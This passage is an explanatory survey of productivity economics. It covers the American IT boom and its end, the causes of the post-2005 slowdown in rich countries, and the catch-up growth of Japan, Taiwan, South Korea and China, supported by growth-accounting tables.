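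Seven years later, they repeated the exercise with Stiroh, using data that covered more years and counting all IT producers. The table shows contributions to growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year. The rows don't sum exactly to the totals because of small adjustments and rounding.

| Source of growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP in producing IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
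| More IT capital per hour | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Other capital and labour quality | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

Producing and using IT added 1.10 points to growth after 1995, slightly more than the whole acceleration of 1.04 points. Faster TFP growth elsewhere added 0.21 points, and slower investment in other equipment and buildings subtracted 0.28 points.

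The first column is a partial answer to Solow. IT supplied 0.74 of the 1.47 points of growth between 1973 and 1995, or half. Computers were in the productivity statistics all along, but growth from other sources was so weak that nobody noticed. (This does not mean that growth would have been half as fast without computers, since firms would have spent the money on something else.)

Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and several co-authors reached similar conclusions using a broader measure of output, which includes the services of owner-occupied houses and durable goods such as cars. Business computers make up a smaller share of output on this measure. Jorgenson and Stiroh estimated that computer hardware added 0.36 points a year to output growth in 1996–98, about double its contribution in 1974–95 but only three-fifths of Oliner and Sichel's figure. Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh later found that IT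 drove the acceleration of 1995–2000 and mattered less afterwards. The two teams' agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but they used much the same method, so it is little evidence that the method is right.

### Which industries sped up

Comparing industries gives a more independent check. If using computers raises productivity, productivity growth should have sped up more in industries that rely heavily on them than in others. If the gains had been confined to computer makers, trouble in that one narrow industry could have ended the whole revival, as Stiroh (2001) pointed out in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*

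Stiroh found that productivity growth sped up in most industries after 1995, with the largest accelerations among the producers and the heaviest users of IT. A longer version of the work, *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival*, also reports a strong correlation between an industry's investment in IT and its output per hour.

This is better evidence that computers helped the firms that bought them than the aggregate accounting is, because the result was not built into the method. It is not proof, since thriving industries may simply have had more money to spend on computers. Barry Bosworth and Jack Triplett found a smaller role for IT in industry data, as did the McKinsey Global Institute.

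### Gordon's doubts

Gordon agreed that the computer industry was improving extremely quickly, but in 1999 he argued that little else was improving. He first removed the part of the acceleration in productivity that he attributed to the business cycle and to changes in how statisticians measured prices. The remaining rise in trend growth, about 0.3 percentage points, equaled the contribution of computer manufacturing alone. On these figures, the rest of the economy's enormous spending on computers had not raised trend productivity.

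The two sides disagreed about how much acceleration there was to explain, but barely about the contribution of computer manufacturing, which Oliner and Sichel put at 0.26 points. After the government revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon raised his estimate of the trend acceleration to about 0.5 points, which left some room for gains outside computer manufacturing.

Gordon's adjustment for the business cycle now looks too large. In a boom, firms work their staff and machines harder, which raises measured productivity. Oliner and colleagues estimated that this added 0.16 points to the acceleration after 1995. But an investment boom also disrupts production while firms install new equipment, and they estimated that this subtracted 0.15 points, almost cancelling the first effect. In the official data, output per hour also kept growing when the boom ended, rising 2.8 percent in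 the recession year of 2001 and 4.4 percent in 2002.

Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had argued that the disruption was far greater. In his model, installing computers reduced output so much that computers had lowered growth since the mid-1970s, and they would add about half a percentage point a year only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that the model counts support, training and upkeep as part of the transition, although mature computer systems need them too. Nobody measures disruption directly, and estimates of computers' contribution to growth in the late 1990s ranged from Kiley's negative figure to more than 0.8 points a year from hardware alone.

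### How the boom ended

Productivity growth sped up after the dot-com crash of 2000, according to the data available in 2007. Spending on IT had fallen sharply, so many analysts expected a slowdown. IT's contribution to productivity growth did drop, by 0.72 points, but the contribution of TFP outside the IT industries rose by more.

One explanation is that the gains from computers arrive late. *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* points out that while a firm reorganises and learns to use new systems, it diverts effort from producing things it can sell. Its measured TFP may therefore fall at first and rise years later. American industry data fit this pattern. On this reading, the strong TFP growth of the early 2000s resulted from the investment of the late 1990s.

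Oliner and colleagues found that the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years. This suggests cost-cutting, as Gordon had also argued, which is a less durable cause because a firm can dismiss its least useful staff only once. Oliner and colleagues also found that IT investment, which had predicted which industries would improve in the 1990s, no longer did so.

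Part of this puzzle may have come from the data. Current official figures show output per hour growing at about 2.8 percent a year both from 1995 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2006, with no second acceleration. The national accounts now count research as investment, which they did not do in 2007. Oliner and colleagues had predicted a change in this direction. When they added firms' investment in intangibles such as organisation and know-how to output, estimated growth rose for the late 1990s and fell for the years after 2000. They also warned that such investment had been sluggish since 2000, which could hold back productivity later.

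The slowdown began before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started it. TFP growth fell from 2.3 percent in 2004 to 1.5 percent in 2005 and 0.3 percent in both 2006 and 2007, and the recession began only in December 2007. Fernald and Jones note that John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was among the first to argue for this earlier date. He also found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce IT or use it intensively. Those industries had led the boom, so the simplest explanation is that their exceptional gains had ended. Other causes may have contributed to slow growth in the years that followed.

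Experts who had just explained the acceleration in detail did not foresee how far growth would fall. In March 2007, Oliner and colleagues put trend growth in output per hour at 2.25 percent a year, with a range of 1.25 to 3.25. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected about 2.4 percent for the following decade. Growth in output per hour averaged 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2017.

### The dynamo and the factory

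Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, had offered a different answer to Solow in 1990, before the boom began. David compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric power. Inventors had a working dynamo in 1868, but manufacturers did not make full use of electricity until the 1920s and 1930s.

The delay came from the need to redesign factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. A manufacturer who merely replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor kept the same building and layout, and gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter and more spacious buildings. Few owners would abandon a working plant to make these changes.

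In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the switch from steam to electricity. Factories began to switch in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing around 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s. David called the redesign "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

The same argument helps explain why the computer boom was mostly American. Firms in Germany and Japan could buy the same machines, yet Bergeaud and colleagues find that the boom never reached the euro area or Japan and was slight in Britain. The explanations they have reported include less educated workforces and stricter regulation of labour and product markets, both of which make it harder to reorganise a firm around new equipment.

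David's comparison is much less useful for dating the gains from computers. A lag of 50 to 60 years from the first electronic computers of the mid-1940s ends between about 1995 and 2005, exactly when the boom happened. Counted from the microprocessor in 1971, the same lag means the main gains should arrive between about 2021 and 2031. The recent pick-up in productivity growth could be read as a second computer wave, but so far it is only a return to normal. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is also 2.2 percent. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend at 2.5 percent and notes that it would rival the earlier boom if it lasted.

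### A temporary lift or a narrow technology

People who expect frontier growth to stay near 2 percent see the computer as the best-measured example of what a general-purpose technology does. It spread through most of the economy, raised productivity growth for about a decade and left output per hour permanently higher. Then growth went back to its earlier pace. If artificial intelligence follows the same course, it will raise productivity growth for about a decade without permanently changing the rate.

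The wave of growth that economists associate with electricity and the engine lasted several times as long as the ten-year computer boom. TFP grew 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, faster than the 1.5 percent of the computer boom and for nearly three times as long, though electricity was only one of several causes. The two waves differ too much in length to give much guidance on how long a third would last.

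People who expect a faster growth mode reply that computers were too narrow to test their view. Computers took over calculation, record-keeping and much of communication, while people went on doing most other work. Rinehart borrows a distinction from Martin Baily and colleagues between an invention like the light bulb, which raises productivity until everyone has one, and an invention like the microscope, which improves research itself and so could raise the growth rate permanently. On this view, computers acted mostly like light bulbs and dynamos, while a machine that could do a scientist's work would act like the microscope.

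This reply seems right about machines that could replace people in nearly all their work, because nothing in the record of 1995–2004 resembles them, but it is weaker for less capable machines. Computers improved faster than almost any other product in history, but economy-wide productivity growth rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, for nine years. Rapid improvement in a technology is therefore not enough to change the long-run rate. Computers were also research tools, and scientists and engineers were among their earliest and heaviest users, yet keeping Moore's law going still took ever more researchers.

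## Why productivity slowed after about 2005

The end of the computer boom can explain a slowdown in the United States, but growth in output per hour also fell by about half or more in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Economists have proposed at least six causes, some of which would have slowed growth for a few years and others permanently.

### The size of the slowdown

Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, compared growth in the decade up to 2005 with the years after. The table gives annual percentage growth in output per hour, and how much of each slowdown growth accounting attributes to TFP and to capital per hour. Changes in the quality of the workforce make up the rest. The American figures start in 1998, and the Japanese ones end in 2015.

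| Country | 1996–2005 | 2006–17 | Slowdown | From TFP | From capital per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 |

If American productivity had kept growing as fast as it did during the computer boom, income per person in 2017 would have been about $12,600, or 21 percent, higher. But Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, finds that output per hour grew only 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly in 2005–15 than in 1974–94, before the boom. Explaining the American slowdown therefore mostly means explaining why the boom ended. The end of a boom does not fully explain the slowdown in Britain, where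 growth nearly stopped.

The split between TFP and capital is less certain than the total. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, compared five versions of the main European productivity database and found that German TFP growth for 1995–2007 ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 percent a year. Goldin and colleagues used the 2019 version, which has the highest growth rates of the five for Germany, France, Britain and the United States, so they may overstate how much TFP slowed. The newest version also shows TFP growth picking up after 1995 in France and Germany. If that is right, northern Europe had its own boom before the slowdown, contrary to the older finding that the computer boom never reached the euro area.

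Faulty statistics explain little of the slowdown. Official figures probably miss some of the value of new digital products, but that error could only produce a slowdown if it grew after 2005. Syverson found that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they made or used. If firms were paying workers to make products they gave away, measured income should have risen above measured output. It did, but Syverson points out that the gap appeared before the slowdown and came from high profits, not wages. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf also found little evidence that the errors had grown. Goldin and colleagues added up the known errors and could attribute 0.21 percentage points of the American slowdown to them, mostly to errors in measuring internet access, mobile phones and streaming.

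Any cause of the slowdown must be large enough to matter, have changed by about 2005, and have operated in most rich countries, because so many economies are unlikely to have slowed together for unrelated reasons. Most proposed causes fail at least one of these tests.

### The financial crisis and weak investment

After the crisis of 2008, banks lent less and customers bought less, so firms put off buying equipment. Governments cut investment too. Workers with older or scarcer equipment produce less per hour. In the United States, growth in capital per hour contributed 1.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 2005 and 0.38 afterwards. Goldin and colleagues cite an estimate that weak demand after the crisis explains about half of the fall in capital's contribution across the rich countries of the OECD.

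The American slowdown began before the financial crisis, which is the main difficulty with blaming the crisis for it. Statistical tests that Fernald and colleagues review place the break after the first quarter of 2006, or as early as the end of 2004.

Weak investment may also be a result of the slowdown, because fewer new machines are worth building when technology improves more slowly. Growth accounting attributes the lost output from those machines to capital. If capital's share of income is 0.4 and capital eventually grows in line with output, a fall of 0.91 points in TFP growth lowers growth in output per hour by 0.91/0.6, or about 1.5 points. The American slowdown was 1.61 points, which leaves only about 0.1 points for independent weakness in investment to explain. Fernald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the ratio of capital to output. In all the countries they studied,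 that ratio and the quality of the workforce together added at least as much to growth after 2007 as before.

A crisis could still have harmed TFP itself, for instance by making firms cut research. Goldin and colleagues cite evidence that TFP growth fell more at firms with weaker finances. But a study of financial crises, mostly before 2008, found that in rich countries they usually reduced employment permanently and did not reduce TFP.

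The timing of Europe's slowdown fits two explanations. TFP in Britain, France and Germany peaked in 2007, which is consistent with either the financial crisis or a slowdown that began in the United States. American productivity gains in an industry take three or four years to show up in Europe, according to an IMF estimate, so a slowdown at the frontier in 2005 would have reached Europe at about the time the banks failed. Fernald and colleagues put most weight on the American slowdown, though they accept that the crisis may have made things worse in some countries. In *The UK Productivity Puzzle in an International Comparative Perspective*, Fernald and Inklaar attribute most of Britain's slowdown to the slowdown at the American frontier.

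American productivity growth stayed slow through a decade of recovery in demand and lending. If the financial crisis were the main cause of the slowdown, growth should have recovered too, which suggests that the crisis was a secondary cause in the United States.

### Ageing, services and schooling

Richer people have smaller families, live longer and spend more of their income on services. The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that the American slowdown results largely from these changes and so is a sign of success. In his accounting, the largest contributor to the slowdown is slower growth of human capital, which covers both how many people work and how skilled they are. Most of that contribution comes from a fall in the number of workers per inhabitant.

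But a fall in the share of people who work slows growth in GDP per person, not necessarily in output per hour. Vollrath's account can therefore explain the slower growth in income per person without explaining most of the productivity slowdown.

Ageing could also lower output per hour if older workers were less productive. Many studies find no such effect, partly because it is hard to separate age from seniority and from the tendency of healthy people to keep working. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with older populations adopt automation faster, which would tend to raise output per hour. Ageing also did not suddenly speed up around 2005.

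The case that a shift to services slowed productivity growth rests on an argument William Baumol made in 1967. Haircuts and nursing are harder to speed up than a production line, and people keep buying services even as services become relatively expensive. Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. If services rise from 60 to 70 percent of the economy, overall growth falls from 1.8 to 1.6 percent, although growth has not slowed in either sector.

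A shift of ten percentage points takes decades, so it cannot produce a sudden drop of more than a point. Goldin and colleagues attribute only 0.02 points of the American slowdown to shifts between industries. Their measure leaves out part of Baumol's effect, but the example suggests this part is small over a single decade. Growth fell within industries instead, with manufacturing accounting for 0.76 points of the American slowdown, wholesale and retail trade for 0.43, and finance for 0.26. Germany is an exception, with 0.41 points from shifts between industries, though other studies have not found this.

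Slower growth in schooling contributed almost nothing to the US slowdown. Improvements in the quality of the workforce added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth before 2005 and 0.17 afterwards. One reason is that less-skilled workers were the most likely to lose their jobs in the recession, which raised the average schooling of those still employed. The levelling-off of American schooling therefore matters more for future growth than for this slowdown. In Britain, workforce quality accounts for 0.39 points of the slowdown, but figures from the national statistics office do not show the same fall.

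Some of these causes would last longer than others. An ageing population slows growth by lowering the share of people at work, but only until the age structure settles. A shift towards services slows growth as long as services improve more slowly than goods.

### Fewer new firms and fewer job changes

Pete Klenow and Huiyu Li found in US records that firms up to five years old employed less than a fifth of workers but produced half of total growth. Young firms bring in new products and methods, and they take staff and customers from less productive rivals.

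Across 18 countries, the rate at which new firms appear and the rate at which firms create and destroy jobs each fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2015. Using American data, Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the ups and downs in individual firms' productivity had grown larger, but firms responded to them with less hiring and firing than before. This is evidence against a possible benign explanation for the decline, that firms had become more alike and workers had less to gain from moving.

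American start-up rates have been falling since the late 1980s, including during the productivity boom, so their decline fits poorly with the timing of the slowdown. High-tech start-ups fit it better, because they surged after 1995 and then collapsed. The decline in start-up rates also varies across countries, and in France and Japan the entry rate fell by at most 1 percentage point.

Demography also explains some of the decline. When the workforce grows slowly, fewer new firms find staff and customers, and existing firms get older and less likely to close. About half of the fall in American job changes reflects an ageing workforce and the disappearance of very short jobs. The demographic part of the decline will persist as long as population growth stays low. Contracts that stop workers from moving between employers are easier to change than demography. One study found that 58 percent of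 major American franchise chains had agreements not to hire one another's staff, though nobody has shown that such agreements slowed productivity growth much.

### Leading firms and the rest

Average productivity growth can slow even when growth at the best firms does not. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, then at the OECD, compared firms in 24 countries from 1997 to 2014. They defined the frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry and year. These firms were three to four times as productive as the others, and the gap widened after 2001, especially in services.

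The gap between frontier firms and the rest would widen somewhat by chance, because good and bad luck each year makes firms drift apart. Andrews and colleagues therefore measured how quickly firms behind the frontier caught up, and found that catch-up had slowed. Productivity also grew more slowly in industries where the gap widened more. The researchers estimate that the average widening was associated with TFP growth 0.6 percentage points a year lower, a large share of the slowdown in most countries.

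But the catch-up rate fell mostly before the financial crisis, while productivity outside the United States was still growing well. French data also contradict the finding. Bergeaud and colleagues report a study of a very large sample of French firms in which leaders did not slow down in the 2000s and followers kept catching up as fast as before. The spread of productivity among French firms still increased, so the problem there may be that too many workers and too much capital stayed in weak firms.

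Low interest rates may have contributed to the slowdown. Real rates have fallen since the mid-1980s, which lets weak firms keep paying their debts and makes poor projects look worthwhile. Bergeaud and colleagues describe a loop in which slow productivity growth reduces the return on capital, which lowers interest rates further. Their estimates for 17 countries are consistent with this loop, but firm-level studies find a link between cheap credit and low productivity mainly in southern Europe, where much of the money that flowed in after the launch of the euro went to inefficient firms. According to Fernald and colleagues, TFP in Italy and Spain fell from 85 percent of the American level in 1995 to 70 percent in 2018.

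Later growth has the best prospects if the cause was slow adoption. In that case, the best technology kept improving at its old pace, and most firms now have a backlog of better methods to copy.

### Market power and intangible capital

Firms now spend much of their money on intangible capital, such as software, designs and ways of organising work. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to use in one more shop. Two models explain how intangible capital could first raise growth and then lower it.

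In a model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, cheaper information technology lets efficient firms run more shops and product lines. They replace less efficient firms, and productivity surges. But eventually an efficient firm that enters a new market finds another efficient firm already there. New products then earn less, so firms do less research, and growth falls.

Maarten De Ridder's model centres on the cost advantage of established firms. For example, an established firm might make a product for $5 because its software does the routine work, while a newcomer without such software would have to spend $8. The newcomer's version would be better, and customers would pay 20 percent more for it. But the established firm can cut its price to $6 and still make money. The newcomer could then charge at most $7.20, which is less than its costs, so it never develops the better product.

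The best numerical evidence comes from David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, who separated American TFP growth into improvements within firms and shifts of business towards more efficient firms. Their calculation depends on estimates of markups, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit. Using their results, Goldin and colleagues find that shifts towards more efficient firms added 0.37 to 0.75 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1997–2005, and 0.09 to 0.32 points in 2006–14. The decline explains 0.06 to 0.66 points of the slowdown, depending on the markup estimates, with an average of 0.38.

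It is harder to say whether market power is to blame. Under standard assumptions,

markup × (1 − profit share of sales) = average cost / marginal cost

If a software firm's average cost is 1.5 times its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), it needs a markup of 1.5 to break even. A rise in markups can therefore reflect higher fixed costs with no extra profit. One estimate that counts overheads as running costs finds that American markups rose only from about 1.1 to 1.15 after 1980, while others find a far larger increase.

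Economists also disagree about whether concentration did harm. Matias Covarrubias and colleagues conclude that it accompanied rising efficiency in the 1990s, when large retailers expanded, but weak investment and productivity after 2000. Using American census data, Sharat Ganapati finds that industries that became more concentrated still tended to have faster productivity growth in recent years. Outside the United States, markups rose mainly within firms, with much less business shifting to high-markup firms, so the American estimate may not apply elsewhere.

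Weaker investment in intangible capital can also slow productivity growth more directly. Firms learn from one another's research and methods, so when one firm invests less in them, others lose as well. Growth in American intangible capital fell from 4.27 to 2.89 percent a year. Past data suggest that each percentage point of such growth adds 0.2 points to TFP growth, so the decline would have reduced TFP growth by 0.28 points. The same calculation gives a loss close to zero for Britain, France and Germany.

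If efficient firms have finished expanding, a one-time gain has ended and growth is back to its earlier pace. The models of Aghion and De Ridder imply a worse outlook, because market structure keeps discouraging innovation until a new technology or a policy change alters that structure.

### Regulation and construction

Building rules can lower productivity by making construction slower and more expensive. They can also lower it by limiting housing in productive cities, so that fewer people can move to the jobs where they would produce most.

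In the British figures that Fernald and colleagues report, construction TFP was flat from 1970 to 1997 and then fell 1.5 percent a year until 2020, though an older method puts the fall at 0.6 percent a year. But construction is too small to have caused much of the general slowdown directly. In the American data, all industries outside manufacturing, trade, finance and information, including construction, together account for only 0.09 points of the slowdown. That figure leaves out the effect of expensive housing on where people work. Goldin and colleagues found hardly any research measuring how these changes in location affected the national slowdown.

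The evidence that other regulation caused the slowdown is also weak. A text analysis of American rules by industry did not show this convincingly. European rules on hiring and competition may explain why Europe gained less from computers, but there is no sign that they became stricter after 2005. Rules that have long been strict can keep a country poorer without explaining why its growth changed. Relaxing them would bring a one-time gain spread over several years.

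### How far the causes overlap

Goldin and colleagues combined the causes they could measure, which also include the slowdown in world trade. Productivity rose as firms moved production to China and eastern Europe, and this gain faded once most of the moves were complete. The last column shows what each cause would imply for later growth.

| Cause | Points of the US slowdown | Implication |
|---|---|---|
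| Investment lost to the crisis | 0.35 | reversible |
| Other weakness in investment | 0.35 | lasting, unless it followed from slower TFP |
| Fewer shifts to efficient firms | 0.38 | end of a one-time gain, or lasting |
| Less learning from others' intangibles | 0.28 | reversible if investment recovers |
| Mismeasurement | 0.21 | no real slowdown |
| Trade | 0.13 | end of a one-time gain |
| Quality of the workforce | −0.01 | none so far |

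These causes add up to 1.70 points, slightly more than the slowdown. The close match is partly luck. The total is 15 percent of the slowdown with the lowest plausible value for every cause, and 195 percent with the highest. The same method gives a total of 2.05 points for Japan, where the slowdown was 0.82 points, and 0.54 points for France, where it was 0.99.

The entries also overlap. The two investment rows contribute 0.70 points, nearly all of which could be capital's normal response to slower TFP growth. Goldin and colleagues attribute half of those 0.70 points to the crisis and half to other causes by judgement, without measuring the shares. The shift to intangible capital affects several rows because it makes output harder to measure, discourages lending and helps efficient firms expand.

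Apart from the investment rows, the table is largely about the computer boom. Efficient firms expanded and intangible investment surged while companies reorganised around computers, and both slowed once the reorganisation was complete. Fernald and colleagues favour this explanation, and treat the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a background factor. It is the best single account of the American slowdown because it fits the date and the industries involved. It does not explain why growth fell so far in Britain, or why Italy and Spain declined from the mid-1990s.

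Cette, Fernald and Mojon are more pessimistic in *Long-run TFP Growth* (2020). They find that adjusting for the quality of workers and equipment leaves most of the slowdown in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan unexplained. They think demographic change and stagnating innovation explain it best. But slow adoption of new technology or poor allocation of resources could equally account for the unexplained part, so it is weak evidence that innovation has stagnated.

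### American recovery and European weakness

Fernald and colleagues, whose data ended in 2022, found that American productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then returned to its slow pre-pandemic trend. Growth has since picked up. Output per hour has grown at about its long-run average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, and the Atlantic Council's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI* puts growth in the most recent two years at 2.4 percent.

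American productivity growth has recovered since the pandemic, even though the population has kept ageing and the economy has not shifted back from services to goods. Neither trend can therefore have caused the slow growth before the pandemic, unless something new, perhaps including AI, has more than offset it. The recovery also counts against the idea that concentrated markets had permanently lowered growth, though in the models of Aghion and De Ridder a new technology could bring another temporary surge.

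Europe has not recovered in the same way. ING's *The reasons behind Europe's productivity problem*, with data to the end of 2025, shows the eurozone lagging within individual sectors, so its mix of industries cannot fully explain the lag. Workers have also moved between sectors in ways that lowered average productivity. Interest rates rose steeply after 2021 without an obvious revival in productivity, which is some evidence against the theory that cheap credit was the main thing keeping weak firms in business.

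Economists disagree about how far Europe has fallen behind. Krugman, in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, doubts that output per hour means what many people think it means in these comparisons. Price levels are a large part of the difficulty. When Fernald and colleagues compared countries at each year's prices, French TFP peaked at 123 percent of the American level in 2002, but that peak does not appear when they start from 1997 prices and project forward. America's lead has also come mainly from information technology. According to the Atlantic Council, American TFP rose more than 178 percent in that sector between 1988 and 2023, compared with 12 percent in the rest of the economy. European buyers share in these gains through lower prices, even though the extra output counts as American.

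If slow growth at the frontier spread to Europe after three or four years, faster growth should spread too. The strongest American years are too recent for that to have happened yet. If European productivity is still weak near the end of the decade while American growth stays above 2 percent, that would suggest Europe's main problem is slow adoption and poor allocation, and make a common slowdown in technology much less likely.

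## What fast catch-up growth shows about the frontier

*The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) reports that average income in China rose from about 2.6 percent of the American level in 1978 to 30 percent in 2023. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had made similar gains earlier. Economies can evidently grow several times faster than 2 percent a year for decades, so something other than a general limit on how fast economies can grow must explain the slower pace at the frontier.

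### Four records

Japan's income per person in 1950 was $3,138 in 2021 dollars. Taiwan reached that level in 1961, South Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. Over the 28 years after each economy was at that level, its income per person rose about sevenfold, or roughly 7 percent a year. Japan, Taiwan and China ended those periods with nearly the same income, and South Korea ended somewhat ahead.

The table adds growth rates from *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013), which divides each country's record into episodes of at least eight years. Except for China's 30 percent, the income shares are rough estimates of each country's income relative to American income in the same prices.

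| Economy | Income relative to the US | 28 years later | Yearly growth in fast episodes | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 18% (1950) | 65% (1978) | 9.0% (1959–70) | 3.4% |
| Taiwan | 14% (1961) | 50% (1989) | 6.8% (1962–94) | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 10% (1972) | over 40% (2000) | 6.3% (1962–82), 8.4% (1982–91) | 4.4% |
| China | 7% (1995) | 30% (2023) | 7.6% (1977–91), 8.6% (1991–2010) | data end |

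Japan in 1978 and China in 2023 had the same income per person. That was about two thirds of the American level for Japan but only 30 percent for China, because American income per person had more than doubled in between.

### The arithmetic of catching up

A simple formula describes a country that is catching up:

growth = frontier growth + b × ln(frontier income / the country's income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is the closing speed, the share of the gap that the country closes each year. At the frontier the logarithm is zero, so the country grows at the frontier rate.

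Suppose the frontier grows 2 percent a year and a country has one fifth of its income. Measured in natural logarithms, the gap between them is ln 5, or 1.61. If the country closes 2 percent of that gap a year, it grows by 2 + 2 × 1.61, or about 5 percent. If it closes 5 percent a year, it grows by 2 + 5 × 1.61, or about 10 percent.

The country's growth slows as its gap with the frontier shrinks. If the gap in log income closes at 5 percent a year, half of it disappears every 14 years, compared with every 35 years at 2 percent. The table shows income relative to the frontier, with the growth rate at the time in brackets.

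| Year | Closing speed 2% | Closing speed 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (5.2%) | 20% (10.0%) |
| 10 | 27% (4.6%) | 38% (6.9%) |
| 20 | 34% (4.2%) | 55% (5.0%) |
| 30 | 41% (3.8%) | 70% (3.8%) |
| 40 | 49% (3.4%) | 80% (3.1%) |

By this measure, Japan closed about 5 percent of its gap each year between 1950 and 1978, Taiwan a little under 4 percent between 1961 and 1989, and China about 2.5 percent between 1978 and 2023.

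The formula describes successful catch-up but doesn't explain why it happens. It also implies that growth should be fastest at the start, but South Korea sped up in 1982 and China in 1991. And many poor countries closed none of the gap. Pritchett and Summers find that for much of the late twentieth century, poorer countries tended to grow slightly more slowly than richer ones. The backlog of foreign technology was available to all of them, so a supply of ideas is not enough to produce catch-up.

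### Young's accounting

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) attributes most of the growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan to more workers, more schooling and more machines. In Singapore, the share of people in work rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990, and investment rose from 11 percent of GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. The share of South Korean workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27 to 75 percent.

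Subtracting these contributions leaves fairly ordinary TFP growth. The table's figures are in percent per year, mostly for 1966–90. Young's TFP figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming. The last column shows higher estimates from Hsieh's *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002), as averaged by Fernald and Neiman (2011) for roughly 1970–90.

| Economy | Output per person | Output per worker | TFP, Young | TFP, Hsieh |
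|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 6.6 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

For comparison, Young cites annual TFP growth of 1.4 percent in the United States from 1947 to 1973, 3.0 percent in France from 1950 to 1973, and 4.1 percent in Japan from 1952 to 1973. On these figures, South Korea's efficiency grew barely faster than that of the post-war United States, while Japan combined heavy investment with fast gains in efficiency.

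Hsieh measured TFP from wages and the return on capital instead of from quantities of output and inputs. All output is paid to somebody, so if the same inputs produce more, workers or owners of capital must earn more per unit of labor or capital. Singapore had piled up so much capital that, without gains in efficiency, the return on it should have fallen steeply. Hsieh found that it stayed constant.

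Fernald and Neiman trace the disagreement over Singapore to subsidised capital and tax breaks that the government gave some firms, which Hsieh's measure of the cost of capital missed. Monopoly profits were also falling, which lowered the total return on capital even though its measured cost held steady. After correcting for both, they find that technology in Singapore got slightly worse, close to Young's result. Output at the favoured firms grew nearly 10 percent a year for two decades with no improvement in technology. The same factors would not create a large gap between the two estimates for Taiwan, so Hsieh's higher figure there is harder to dismiss.

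A different objection is that growth accounting separates capital from the technology that comes with it. A firm that buys a foreign machine also gets the design built into it, but the accounts record the purchase as capital. Jones prefers a version of growth accounting that credits TFP with the investment that better technology prompts. Applied to Young's figures, which exclude farming, this version attributes about half of the growth in output per worker to TFP in South Korea and 60 percent in Taiwan, compared with 80 percent in American business since 1948.

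A shortage of capital alone also doesn't plausibly explain why China was poor. If China had lacked only capital in 1978, the standard growth model implies that new capital would have earned about 500 percent a year. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues get realistic returns by having Chinese technology catch up gradually in their model, and they attribute 80 percent of the growth in Chinese income per person from 1978 to 2023 to total factor productivity (TFP). Exports helped East Asian firms learn foreign technology, according to a 1993 World Bank study that Birdsall describes in *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*.

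Young's result is strong for Singapore but much weaker as a general account of East Asia. Most of these economies probably needed both investment and borrowed methods, since either alone would have run into diminishing returns.

### Why the miracles slowed

The easiest foreign methods to adopt run out first. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, TFP rose quickly relative to the American level, then stopped catching up. The return on capital also fell as capital accumulated. In China it fell sharply after 2008, to a level much lower than in the earlier Asian miracles, although investment stayed very high. The sources of growth that Young measured were also limited, because a country can move its farm workers into factories only once and cannot keep doubling the share of people in work.

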